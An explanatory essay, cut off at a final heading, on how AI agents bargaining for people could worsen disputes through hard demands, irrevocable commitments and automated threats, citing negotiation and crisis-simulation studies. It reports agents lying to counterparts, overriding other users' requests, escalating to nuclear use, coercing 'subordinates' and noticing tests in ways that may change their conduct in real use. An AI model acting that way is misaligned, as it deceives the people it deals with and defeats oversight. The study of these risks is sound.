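# How AI agents that bargain for people could worsen human conflicts

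## The concern and the bargaining ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program that can carry out a multi-step task for someone, and companies have used them to negotiate contracts since at least 2021. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and machines can achieve gains that require working together, worry that agents bargaining for people will make some human disputes harder to settle.

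Suppose two business partners, Ana and Ben, are closing their café. A buyer will pay $100,000 for the lease and equipment if the partners agree by Friday on how to split the money. Otherwise the buyer will leave and the café will be worth nothing. Ana and Ben are barely speaking, so each sends an AI agent told to get as much as possible. Ana's agent demands $70,000 and says it has no authority to take less. Ben's agent does the same for him. Friday passes without an agreement, and they lose the sale. If Ana and Ben had met in person, both tired and worried about rent, they might well have agreed, however grudgingly, to split the money evenly.

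In a worse case, Ben's agent might threaten to report an old licensing breach, which would cost both partners a fine, unless Ana takes $30,000. If Ana's agent has orders never to give in to threats, and Ben's agent cannot withdraw one, Ben's agent will file the report and both partners will pay the fine.

### Terms, and three neighbouring problems

Ana and Ben are *principals*, the people or organisations an agent acts for. Their agents are *delegates*, which bargain or decide without asking about each step. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation among several parties, distinguishes delegates from AI advisors and coaches, which leave the decision to the person.

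The partners are in a *mixed-motive situation*, meaning that their interests partly agree (both want the sale) and partly clash (each wants the larger share). The *disagreement outcome* is what each gets if there is no deal, here zero. *Hard bargaining* means demanding a large share and conceding little, at the risk of no deal. An *impasse* is a negotiation that ends without a deal although some deal would have been better for both sides. A *commitment* binds someone to a course of action by making it impossible to back out or by leaving them worse off if they do. It is *credible* if the other side believes it. A *threat* is an announcement that one side will harm the other unless the other complies.

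*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines *conflict* as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that could be better for one party without being worse for another. This includes wars and lawsuits, as well as an overfished lake and the café's missed sale. It doesn't include a 70/30 split, even if Ben thinks the split is unfair, because raising his share would mean cutting Ana's. The definition therefore leaves out unfairness, which is a legitimate but separate concern.

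Conflict is also different from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its principal intends. Both café delegates did as they were told. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Even a properly aligned delegate that knows Ana prefers $50,000 to nothing might demand more, because it does not know whether Ben's side will concede. A higher demand brings more if Ben's side accepts it but is more likely to be refused, so a faithful delegate can take a reasonable gamble and lose.

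Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but fail to act together. In an experiment by the same group, two AI drivers, one trained on American rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass and the other on Indian rules, failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Versions without this training failed in 2 of 40. Neither driver stood to gain from blocking the ambulance, but one pulled right and the other left. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although the public would rather they competed. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

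### Two founding texts

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination, and the rest of the field has used this distinction. Vertical coordination is between a person and the machine that serves them, where the person's wishes have priority. Alignment research is mostly about this kind. Horizontal coordination is between several principals whose preferences all count, and it raises problems of bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment that vertical work tends to neglect. Dafoe and colleagues also expected progress in AI to shift coordination "down" from two people, each with some help from software, to their two machines, as when self-driving cars work out between themselves who goes first at a junction.

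The concern is that the skills that help an agent cooperate also help it coerce. Understanding what the other side needs also shows where that side is vulnerable, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Developers who train agents to cooperate may therefore unintentionally make them better at coercion.

Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless think that broad gains in cooperative skill are probably good on balance. One of their reasons is that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard end up roughly where they started, while gains in cooperation add up. They say this works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive coercion they rely on deterrence, and cite the restraint that leaders with nuclear weapons show towards each other. The café example suggests a gap in this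 argument, because the chess comparison covers who comes out ahead but not whether the parties reach a deal. Two equally stubborn delegates gain no advantage over each other, but both get nothing because they reach no deal.

Five years later, Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty authors writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, were more pessimistic. They grant that AI could help settle conflicts by searching through more possible deals, monitoring agreements or mediating. But the selfish incentives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to adopt AI for an edge over the other. Delegation is therefore "far from guaranteed to lead to more cooperative outcomes", and in some circumstances it could increase both the speed and the scale of conflict. They do not expect smarter agents to solve this by default, because greater ability does not remove the incentives that make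 bargaining fail.

The claim is that this could happen, and the group don't estimate how often it would. They also say that they leave out nearly all the benefits of systems with many agents, so their text is more useful as a list of mechanisms than as a forecast.

### The argument in five premises

Neither text sets the worry out as a single chain. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. People with clashing interests will delegate bargaining to AI agents.
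2. They will pick or instruct their delegates for advantage.
3. The delegates will be tougher than the people they replace, or less able to back down.
4. When both sides do this, more disputes will end in impasse or in threats carried out.
5. People will bear the loss.

The first premise is already true in corporate purchasing. Fortune (2021) described a chatbot from the company Pactum that automated contract negotiations for Walmart and other large corporations. The motive was cost. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than they could gain. By Pactum's own figures, more than 50 large companies now run $55 billion of spending through its software, and Honeywell alone has used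 it for over 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

These systems vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, place companies on a scale from assisted to fully autonomous. At the assisted end, software drafts terms and flags risks while a person negotiates. In the middle, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used systems that bargain over maintenance contracts within limits, and at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. At the autonomous end, Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. Only this last case is full delegation. Revilla and Saenz also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027, but that forecast includes tools that only assist a human negotiator.

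Where software does have authority, the terms it agrees to bind the company, and companies' rules about what agents may do are still catching up, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, adds that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to deal with one by one, so a systematic error, like a gain, spreads across all those contracts.

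This evidence supports a mild form of the first premise. Walmart's chatbot negotiated with human suppliers, so only one side had a delegate, and a retailer haggling over payment terms with a supplier it wants to keep is quite different from the case of Ana and Ben. Consumer agents are even less like that case. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) describes Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet, all released since September 2026, and a Walmart scheme that lets customers authorize an agent to spend up to a limit such as $50 or $200. People have become willing to let agents spend their money, but these agents only search, compare and pay, and don't yet haggle.

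Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to having delegates on both sides bargain over real goods. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, had its Claude model interview them about what they would buy and sell, and let their agents haggle with no human sign-off. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees tried to gain an advantage through their instructions, in line with the second premise. One told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another asked to come across as nice and "not a haggler", since the buyers would be colleagues.

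Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales, but the choice of model did. In parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker version of Claude. For the same item, the stronger version earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not notice, and the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically. So a principal who wanted a better deal would have done better to pay for a more capable agent than to tell an agent to bargain aggressively. This weakens the link between the second premise and the third, since a capable bargainer need not be stubborn. However, the market was friendly, and Anthropic expects agents working for corporations to face quite different incentives.

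The third premise, that delegates will be tougher or less able to back down, so far rests mostly on theory. Hammond and colleagues offer two reasons for it. First, developers who select agents by how well they do relative to others may select for aggression or spite, since one agent's loss then counts as another's gain. Second, some commitments are credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives principals a reason to give up control. Current models can show the opposite fault. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models found the best split of resources in 84% of runs with a normal partner, but in only 14% with a partner who pushed and threatened to walk away.

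The fourth premise has some support from simulations. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that AI driving agents reached agreement in 69.4% of 1,080 bargaining trials, and that fairness-minded pairs generally agreed more often than pairs in which both agents were aggressive. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent with ruthless instructions whose counterparts routinely walked away. By contrast, *Choose Your Agent* cites a study in which delegation increased cooperation in a collective-risk dilemma, a game where a group suffers a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. It also notes that few experiments on people working with AI have tested full delegation.

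The fifth premise is the easiest to accept, because a delegate doesn't bear the losses from a negotiation. Revilla and Saenz remind companies that they, not the software, are responsible if an AI tool makes a mistake in a negotiation. Some of the loss may also fall on people who never chose a delegate, such as the café's staff.

### Dividing 100

A small game shows how the third and fourth premises fit together. The two delegates divide 100 units, which are thousands of dollars in Ana and Ben's case. Each delegate chooses a soft or a hard demand once, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Ana's share and the second is Ben's.

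| | Ben's delegate is soft | Ben's delegate is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's delegate is soft** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Ana's delegate is hard** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

A delegate does better by being hard against a soft opponent, which gets it 70 instead of 50, and by being soft against a hard one, which gets it 30 instead of nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which one side is hard and the other gives way, and each delegate would like to be the hard one.

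If nothing settles who gives way, game theorists look to the *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side makes a hard demand with a probability *p* that leaves the other side equally well off with either demand. A delegate that makes a soft demand gets 50 when the opponent is soft and 30 when it is hard, an average of 50 − 20*p*. One that makes a hard demand gets 70 when the opponent is soft and nothing otherwise, an average of 70 − 70*p*. The two averages are equal when *p* = 0.4. Both delegates then make hard demands in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of talks, and those talks fail. Each side averages 42, compared with 50 if both always made soft demands. This is the baseline for sensible bargainers of any kind, even without AI.

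If delegation raised hard play to 70% on both sides, 49% of talks would fail, about three times as many as before, and each side would average 25.5.

But that situation would be unstable. Against an opponent who is hard 70% of the time, a soft demand earns 36 on average and a hard one only 21, so a principal who noticed would tell the delegate to make softer demands. The damage lasts only if something prevents that correction. Principals may learn how the other side's delegate behaves too late, or may be unable to change their own during a negotiation. They may also refuse to soften because visible stubbornness can get them a larger share. If Ana can prove that her delegate cannot concede, Ben's best reply is to take the 30. But if Ben has proved the same thing at the same moment, both get nothing.

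Hard play can also become more common without anyone making a mistake. Suppose delegates can quickly find another buyer who offers less, so that each side gets 10 from an impasse instead of nothing. A hard demand now averages 70 − 60*p*, and the balance moves to *p* = 0.5. A quarter of talks fail. Each side averages 40, down from 42 when an impasse left it with nothing, because the better fallback leads both delegates to make hard demands more often.

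## Hard bargaining and failure to compromise

The delegates in the divide-100 game lose deals because each gambles that the other will give way. Bargainers can also lose a deal because they don't know what the other side would accept, or because they disagree about what is fair. Most experiments with AI negotiators test the first cause, and few could detect a disagreement about fairness.

### Three causes of impasse

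Hidden information can prevent a deal, as can the gamble in the divide-100 game. In a variation on the café story, Ben can keep the coffee machines and run a stall if the sale falls through, and only he knows what that would be worth to him. Ana's delegate estimates that it could be anything from nothing to $60,000, with every figure equally likely, and has time for one final offer. If it offers Ben *x* thousand dollars, he accepts with probability *x*/60 and Ana keeps 100 − *x*. Her average take is (100 − *x*) × *x*/60, which is highest at *x* = 50, so $50,000 is the best offer the delegate can make with what it knows. Ben accepts it five times in six. Otherwise, the stall is worth more than $50,000 to him and the sale falls through, although $60,000 would have satisfied him and left Ana with $40,000.

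If Ben says what the stall is worth, Ana's delegate has little reason to believe him, because he would gain by naming a high figure even if the true one were low. AI delegates have the same problem. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents negotiated about as well as MBA students, recorded lie rates of about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 32% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models from xAI lied much less. If delegates lie this often, the other side has good reason to doubt an honest one.

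Now suppose that Ana put up the money to open the café, while Ben worked there for three years, mostly unpaid. Each tells a delegate to accept any fair split and refuse an unfair one. Ana's delegate divides the $100,000 according to money invested, which gives Ana 70%, while Ben's divides it according to hours worked, which gives Ben 70%. Each delegate rejects the other's offer as unfair, and more information would not help, because both already know all the facts and neither is bluffing. In 2021 Julian Stastny and colleagues called this normative disagreement, and argued that it can prevent agents from cooperating even when each is built to cooperate.

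### Do people choose tough delegates?

Many people tell their AI agents to seek an advantage, at least in a contest. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed an agent that ruthlessly exploited every weakness would do best.

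Evidence from a different kind of situation points the other way. In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported that people programmed autonomous vehicles to act more cooperatively than they acted when driving themselves. The researchers attributed this to programming making the selfish short-term reward less salient. But their participants were choosing between private comfort and a collective good, and had no single opponent to beat. Someone briefing an agent for a dispute over money may think more like an entrant in the MIT contest.

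Telling an AI agent to bargain hard does not guarantee that it will. In the Project Deal office market, sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item sold, but after accounting for asking prices, Anthropic could not distinguish the remaining gap from chance. These sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, perhaps only because they owned better things.

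Claude followed at least some of its instructions. When one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, Claude did so all week. The agents seem to have been able to adopt a manner of speaking without bargaining any differently, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

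Project Swap also found a problem unrelated to toughness, which was that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they served. Anthropic compared the agents' rankings of ten books with their principals' own rankings and found that they agreed on 61% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. A delegate can therefore know too little about its own side as well as the other. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a case in which the agent did have a target price. The buyer hoped to get an iPhone for $500, but the agent bargained the usual $1,000 price down to $900 and bought it, a deal the buyer didn't want. The same kind of error could lose a deal if a delegate held out for something its principal would happily have given up.

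### Does toughness pay?

In the MIT competition, every agent negotiated with every other. They bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and over a rental contract and a job offer, which each involved several issues, so the two sides could trade concessions. Each agent's instructions included the option to walk away. An early analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000.

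Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and for dominance. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in all the settings. In the rental and job negotiations they also earned more points overall, mainly because they avoided impasse. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

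A principal could easily misread this pattern. Suppose a cold delegate closes five contracts out of ten and saves $14,000 on each, for a total of $70,000, while a warmer one closes nine and saves $10,000 on each, for a total of $90,000. A purchasing department that judges them by savings per signed contract will choose the cold one. So people may keep choosing tough delegates to gain an advantage even where toughness loses money, particularly if nobody records the deals that failed.

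The researchers treated warmth and dominance as separate traits, so an agent could be friendly and still hold to its price. Walsh notes that warmth alone was not enough and that agents also had to stand up for their own interests. The results therefore count against rude agents, but less clearly against polite ones that demand a lot. They may also apply when the counterpart is a person, since the team had people negotiate with the agents too and found a correlation of 0.54 between human and AI ratings of how a negotiation had felt.

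### When both sides are tough

The clearest support for the fourth premise, that two tough delegates will fail more often, comes from the simulated driving agents, which bargained over shares of road space. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, one agent represented all the autonomous vehicles and the other all the human-driven ones. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay cut the value of any outcome by 10%. If five rounds passed without a deal, the rules divided the road in proportion to traffic.

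By then the road was worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its original value. Any pair that failed could have agreed on the same division in the first round, and each side would have been about 52% better off.

The researchers told some agents to get as much road as possible, even at the other side's expense, and others to look for a fair division. Across trials with and without background knowledge about traffic, two aggressive agents reached agreement only 31% of the time, while two fairness-minded agents did so in 269 of 270 trials. When just one agent was fairness-minded, the rate was 74%, so a single fairness-minded agent prevented most of the failures. These mixed pairs agreed more often when the fairness-minded agent represented the autonomous vehicles (85%) than when it represented the human-driven ones (63%).

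The failures did not look like calculated gambles. Just after being pressed to concede, agents raised their own claims 67% of the time in negotiations that broke down, compared with 42% in those that succeeded. In one transcript, the two claims initially added up to 105% of the road, so a small concession from either side would have settled the matter, but by the end they added up to 142%.

For the driving agents, hostile words mattered less than the figures they named. After one agent pushed for a concession, the other pushed back about equally often whether or not the pair eventually agreed. The MIT agents' manner seems to have mattered more. One likely reason is that their counterparts could walk out, while the driving agents could only keep naming figures until the rounds ran out.

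The study leaves an obvious gap in the evidence for the fourth premise because no people played the same game. People told to grab as much road as they could might have failed just as often. But the study does show that instructions can matter a great deal, contrary to what Project Deal suggested. The results may differ because of the model, or because of the game, since the aggressive driving agents had a single opponent and a fixed amount to divide.

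*Choose Your Agent*, an experiment that did include people, found the opposite of what the premise predicts. Its 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and made offers such as seven red chips for three green ones. Every group played three games. In one, players could ask an AI advisor for recommendations. In another, they could ask an AI coach to comment on their own ideas, and in the third, they could let an AI delegate act for them.

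Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains, but 19% of participants preferred it, compared with 44% for the advisor. The advisor, coach and delegate all used the same model, whose proposals created more joint value than human ones in all three games. But people using the advisor or coach changed or ignored its suggestions and moved back towards the more cautious trades they would have made anyway. Delegates also helped players who did not use them, whose gains rose by 21.6% because they had more good offers to accept.

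In this game, the delegates found good deals that people missed. Two features of the game probably helped. Players decided each turn whether to use the delegate, so nobody was stuck with a stubborn one. The game also rewarded finding chip swaps that both sides liked, which is a different skill from dividing a fixed sum with someone who wants all of it.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people.

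The two findings are compatible, because separate delegates might do better than people trading directly and still do worse than a single shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues did not test people dealing with one another. Some of the failures in their study were also due to miscoordination. Requiring agents to read their messages before ordering food fixed more failed orders than running the task again, which suggests that some groups failed because agents hadn't read each other's messages.

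### Models that give in, and models that meet only themselves

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the limits. When selling, several of the models revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

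A delegate that is so easy to please won't cause an impasse, though its principal may wish it had held out for more. But the same models could also be rigid, and by the researchers' measure, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid as a seller than people were. The models mostly failed to adjust when the researchers gave one side better alternatives or more time. In the versions with background information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano's deals closed at or near $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini's at $225,000, almost regardless of which side was stronger.

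Each model in that study bargained only with a copy of itself. Two copies that settle at $225,000 will agree every time, so the deal rate will look excellent. The study didn't pair sellers and buyers that habitually settle at different figures, where the clash over fairness should appear. The driving study and the MIT competition also used one model on both sides, and Project Deal used two versions of Claude. All four may therefore understate how often delegates from different companies would fail to agree.

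Researchers at Yale have run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes the aim as finding out which model comes out ahead and why, and gives no results. A ranking of winners would help someone choose a delegate, but the fourth premise depends on how often two different models fail to reach a deal they should have made.

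### From office markets to bitter disputes

An employee whose agent failed to buy a bicycle in Project Deal could spend the $100 on something else, but Ana has only one business partner. That difference may affect whether toughness works, because the ruthless agents in the MIT competition did badly mainly when their counterparts walked away. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme, since a side with very poor alternatives may stay and put up with cold treatment. Divorcing couples and feuding neighbours often have poor alternatives too, so a tough agent would be penalised less in their disputes than in a market.

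The MIT entrants also tried their agents in a test negotiation, received feedback, and had five days to experiment before submitting a final version. Someone who uses an agent to negotiate their only divorce has no such chance to discover that their instructions were too aggressive.

Spite can also rule out deals. People in these markets had little reason to want a colleague to lose, but in a bitter dispute each side may care about the other's loss as well as its own gain. Suppose Ana would give up 50 cents to cost Ben a dollar. If she gets *a* thousand dollars of the $100,000 they are dividing and he gets the rest, the deal is worth *a* − 0.5 × (100 − *a*) to her, which is better than no deal only if *a* is above 33.3. If Ben feels the same way, one of them will reject any split outside the range from 33/67 to 67/33, including the 70/30 split that either would have accepted before. If each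 would give up a full dollar to cost the other a dollar, only an even split remains, and it is worth no more to them than losing the sale. A delegate that faithfully represented either of them would refuse the same deals.

None of this proves that delegates would make such disputes worse, because people in bitter disputes are poor negotiators themselves. Two delegates that exchange offers without insults might find a split that Ana and Ben would have walked out before discussing. To find out, researchers would have to assign half of a group of people already in conflict to negotiate in person and half to negotiate through AI agents, then count the deals in each half, which none of these experiments did.

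## Threats and commitments that cannot be withdrawn

The agents in the MIT competition and the driving study could always lower their demands in the next message. An agent that can't lower its demands is in one way more useful to the person it bargains for, because the other side must either accept them or get nothing.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a buyer who can prove they cannot pay more than a certain price leaves the seller to take that price or lose the sale. One way to arrange this is to send a human agent whose instructions are hard to change. Schelling also observed that extortionists employ thugs and sadists, because a victim may doubt that the boss would bother to carry out a threat but not that a sadist would.

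In the divide-100 game, a side that visibly binds itself first gets 70 instead of 50. The commitment must be visible because, if Ben's delegate doesn't realise that Ana's cannot concede, it will bargain as usual, and Ana will only have lost her chance to avoid an impasse. Ana must also be unable to send her delegate new instructions, or Ben's side will wait for her to do so.

Current agents have trouble proving any of this. Ana's agent said that it had no authority to take less than $70,000, but she could have told it to say so, and several leading models lied often in the PieArena negotiations. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent could, in principle, get better proof by reading another's code, or running it on test cases, to learn what it will do. They hope this will build trust, but note that it has no practical uses yet. The same checks would make an instruction to refuse any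 compromise just as believable as an instruction to cooperate.

The ability to commit can also prevent conflict. Hammond and colleagues mention a theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power. If Russia had been able to bind itself not to expand, Germany would have had less to fear. An AI system might also commit to erasing a secret after using it, which no person can reliably do.

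### When both sides try to bind themselves

Two economic models explain why sensible negotiators may lock in hard demands at the same time. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford considered negotiators who commit to a demand before learning how much they would lose by backing down. Each takes a reasonable gamble, but if both would lose too much by backing down, they are stuck. In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen assumed that a negotiator gives up little by trying to bind themselves to a demand, and that the attempt works with some probability *q* below one. They found that both sides will try, so talks fail with probability *q*², the chance that both attempts succeed.

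Suppose Ana and Ben can each try to lock a delegate into demanding $99,000 of the $100,000 at stake in the café sale, and each lock holds half the time. If neither lock holds, the delegates split the money evenly. If Ben doesn't try, Ana averages $74,500 by trying and $50,000 by not trying. If Ben does try, she averages $37,500 by trying and $25,500 by not trying. Giving way to Ben's demand would leave her only $1,000, so she loses little more if both locks hold and the sale fails. Ben has the same incentives, so they both try, and a quarter of the time both locks hold and they lose the sale.

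If better technology makes the lock hold 90% of the time, each partner still does better by trying it, but 81% of sales fail and the partners average only $9,500 each. This greater reliability is the best theoretical reason to expect AI delegates to do worse than people. A person who swears never to accept less than $99,000 may well relent on Friday afternoon, but a program may still hold to that demand.

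The result depends on both sides committing before they see what the other has done. If Ben sees Ana's lock before he commits, he takes the $1,000 and the sale goes ahead. Each of them therefore has a reason to commit first, a situation Daniel Kokotajlo called a "commitment race" in a 2019 essay. Agents in such a race may commit as early as possible, before they have thought through what they are committing to.

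Speed alone doesn't cause a collision. If Ana's lock becomes visible even a second before Ben's takes effect, Ben's delegate can still give way if it is fast enough. A collision is more likely when principals fix their instructions privately, days before the talks, because neither delegate then learns of the other's lock until it is too late to give way.

### A threat in numbers

A refused threat can leave people worse off than if they had never negotiated. Suppose the café sale went through, but Ana now demands another $40,000 from Ben and threatens a groundless lawsuit if he refuses. The suit would cost him $60,000 in legal fees and lost business, and it would cost her $10,000. If Ana were handling this herself, Ben could reasonably refuse, because she would only lose money by suing him and so probably wouldn't.

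But suppose Ana's delegate will file the suit automatically unless the money arrives. If Ben thinks it will do so with probability *q*, refusing costs him an average of $60,000 × *q*, and paying costs him $40,000. He pays if *q* is above two thirds and he believes that paying will end the matter. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

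Even an uncertain threat can work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall Schelling's example of two mountaineers tied together. Neither believes the other would jump, but one can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge. Similarly, a delegate that would sue only one time in four could still extract almost $15,000 from Ben.

Ben could also bind himself by giving his own delegate an unchangeable order never to pay. The table shows each side's gain or loss in thousands of dollars, with Ana's result first.

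| | Ben's delegate is free to pay | Ben's delegate can never pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana's delegate is locked into suing** | 40, −40 | −10, −60 |

If Ana learns of Ben's order first, she has no reason to make the threat and nobody loses anything. If Ben learns of her threat first, he pays. If neither finds out in time, Ben's delegate refuses, Ana's delegate sues, and Ana and Ben lose $70,000 between them.

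Ana's threat can be profitable even if Ben will probably refuse, because she gains $40,000 if he pays and loses only $10,000 if he doesn't. She profits on average if he is more than 20% likely to pay. Someone who automated the same threat against 100 people could make $500,000 even if only 30 paid. The targets would lose $5.4 million in total, mostly because of the lawsuits against those who refused.

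### Taking people out of the loop

A threat is less believable when a person can call it off. If Ben thinks there is more than one chance in three that Ana will cancel the lawsuit at the last moment, he will refuse to pay. Ana therefore has a reason to give up her power to intervene, as Hammond and colleagues warn, even though that power protects everyone from a mistake.

Their example is Perimeter, a Soviet system better known as "Dead Hand", meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. They describe it as automatic and largely irrevocable. Schwartz and Horowitz call it only semi-autonomous. By their account, once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed the authority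 to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which limited its value as a deterrent.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and did not pass the warning on. A system that launched automatically would have left no one to make that judgment. But people don't always use the control they have. In Iraq in 2003, the operators of an automated American missile defence system had a minute to override it. They trusted it and let it shoot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

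Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to help. Some read a vague warning, and others read an explicit nuclear threat in which either people or an automated system controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence in all three samples that automation made explicit threats more credible or more effective, although the results were somewhat inconsistent. The public, but not the politicians, also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely.

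That supports Schelling's logic, at least for imagined nuclear threats. But the same experiments suggest that the advantage may be costly to keep, because the automated threat made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to disarm than the vague warning did. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no such norm covers an AI agent that files lawsuits.

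### Do AI models back down when they can?

A delegate might refuse to back down even when it is free to. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models run eight invented nations. All five models showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions, though those models are now old. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues made a rare direct comparison with people and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

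In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose what to actually do without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that gave ground to the opponent, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, anything from an alert to a strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

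Deadlines may have made escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Many negotiations, including the café sale, also have deadlines.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence is one game per model, played against a copy of itself, and the results are inconsistent. Two copies of Claude that treated each other's signals as credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7, while two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

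The models' refusal to concede is more relevant to delegates, but the game may have encouraged it. Every game produced a winner, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as risk-tolerant. Nobody ran the same game with people. The models could also change course every turn, so their behaviour is evidence of stubbornness but little evidence of what binding commitments would do.

Models seem less aggressive when they answer a single question than when they face an opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate, and asked what a state should do. In those crises, each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers. Most of these recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also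 recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. Repeated pressure from an opponent may explain the difference between the two projects, although they also used different models and rules.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. It would be hard to make a credible threat through a delegate this inconsistent, because Ben could not tell whether its chance of suing was above two thirds. But the principal could have a few lines of ordinary code file the suit and use the AI model only for the talking.

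A model's role may also affect how coercive it is. In tests described in *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, telling AI agents they were managing a subordinate, instead of working with a peer, led to high levels of coercion in every model except Anthropic's. This framing also made the models more likely to notice they were being tested, so they might behave differently in real use.

### Agents with incompatible orders

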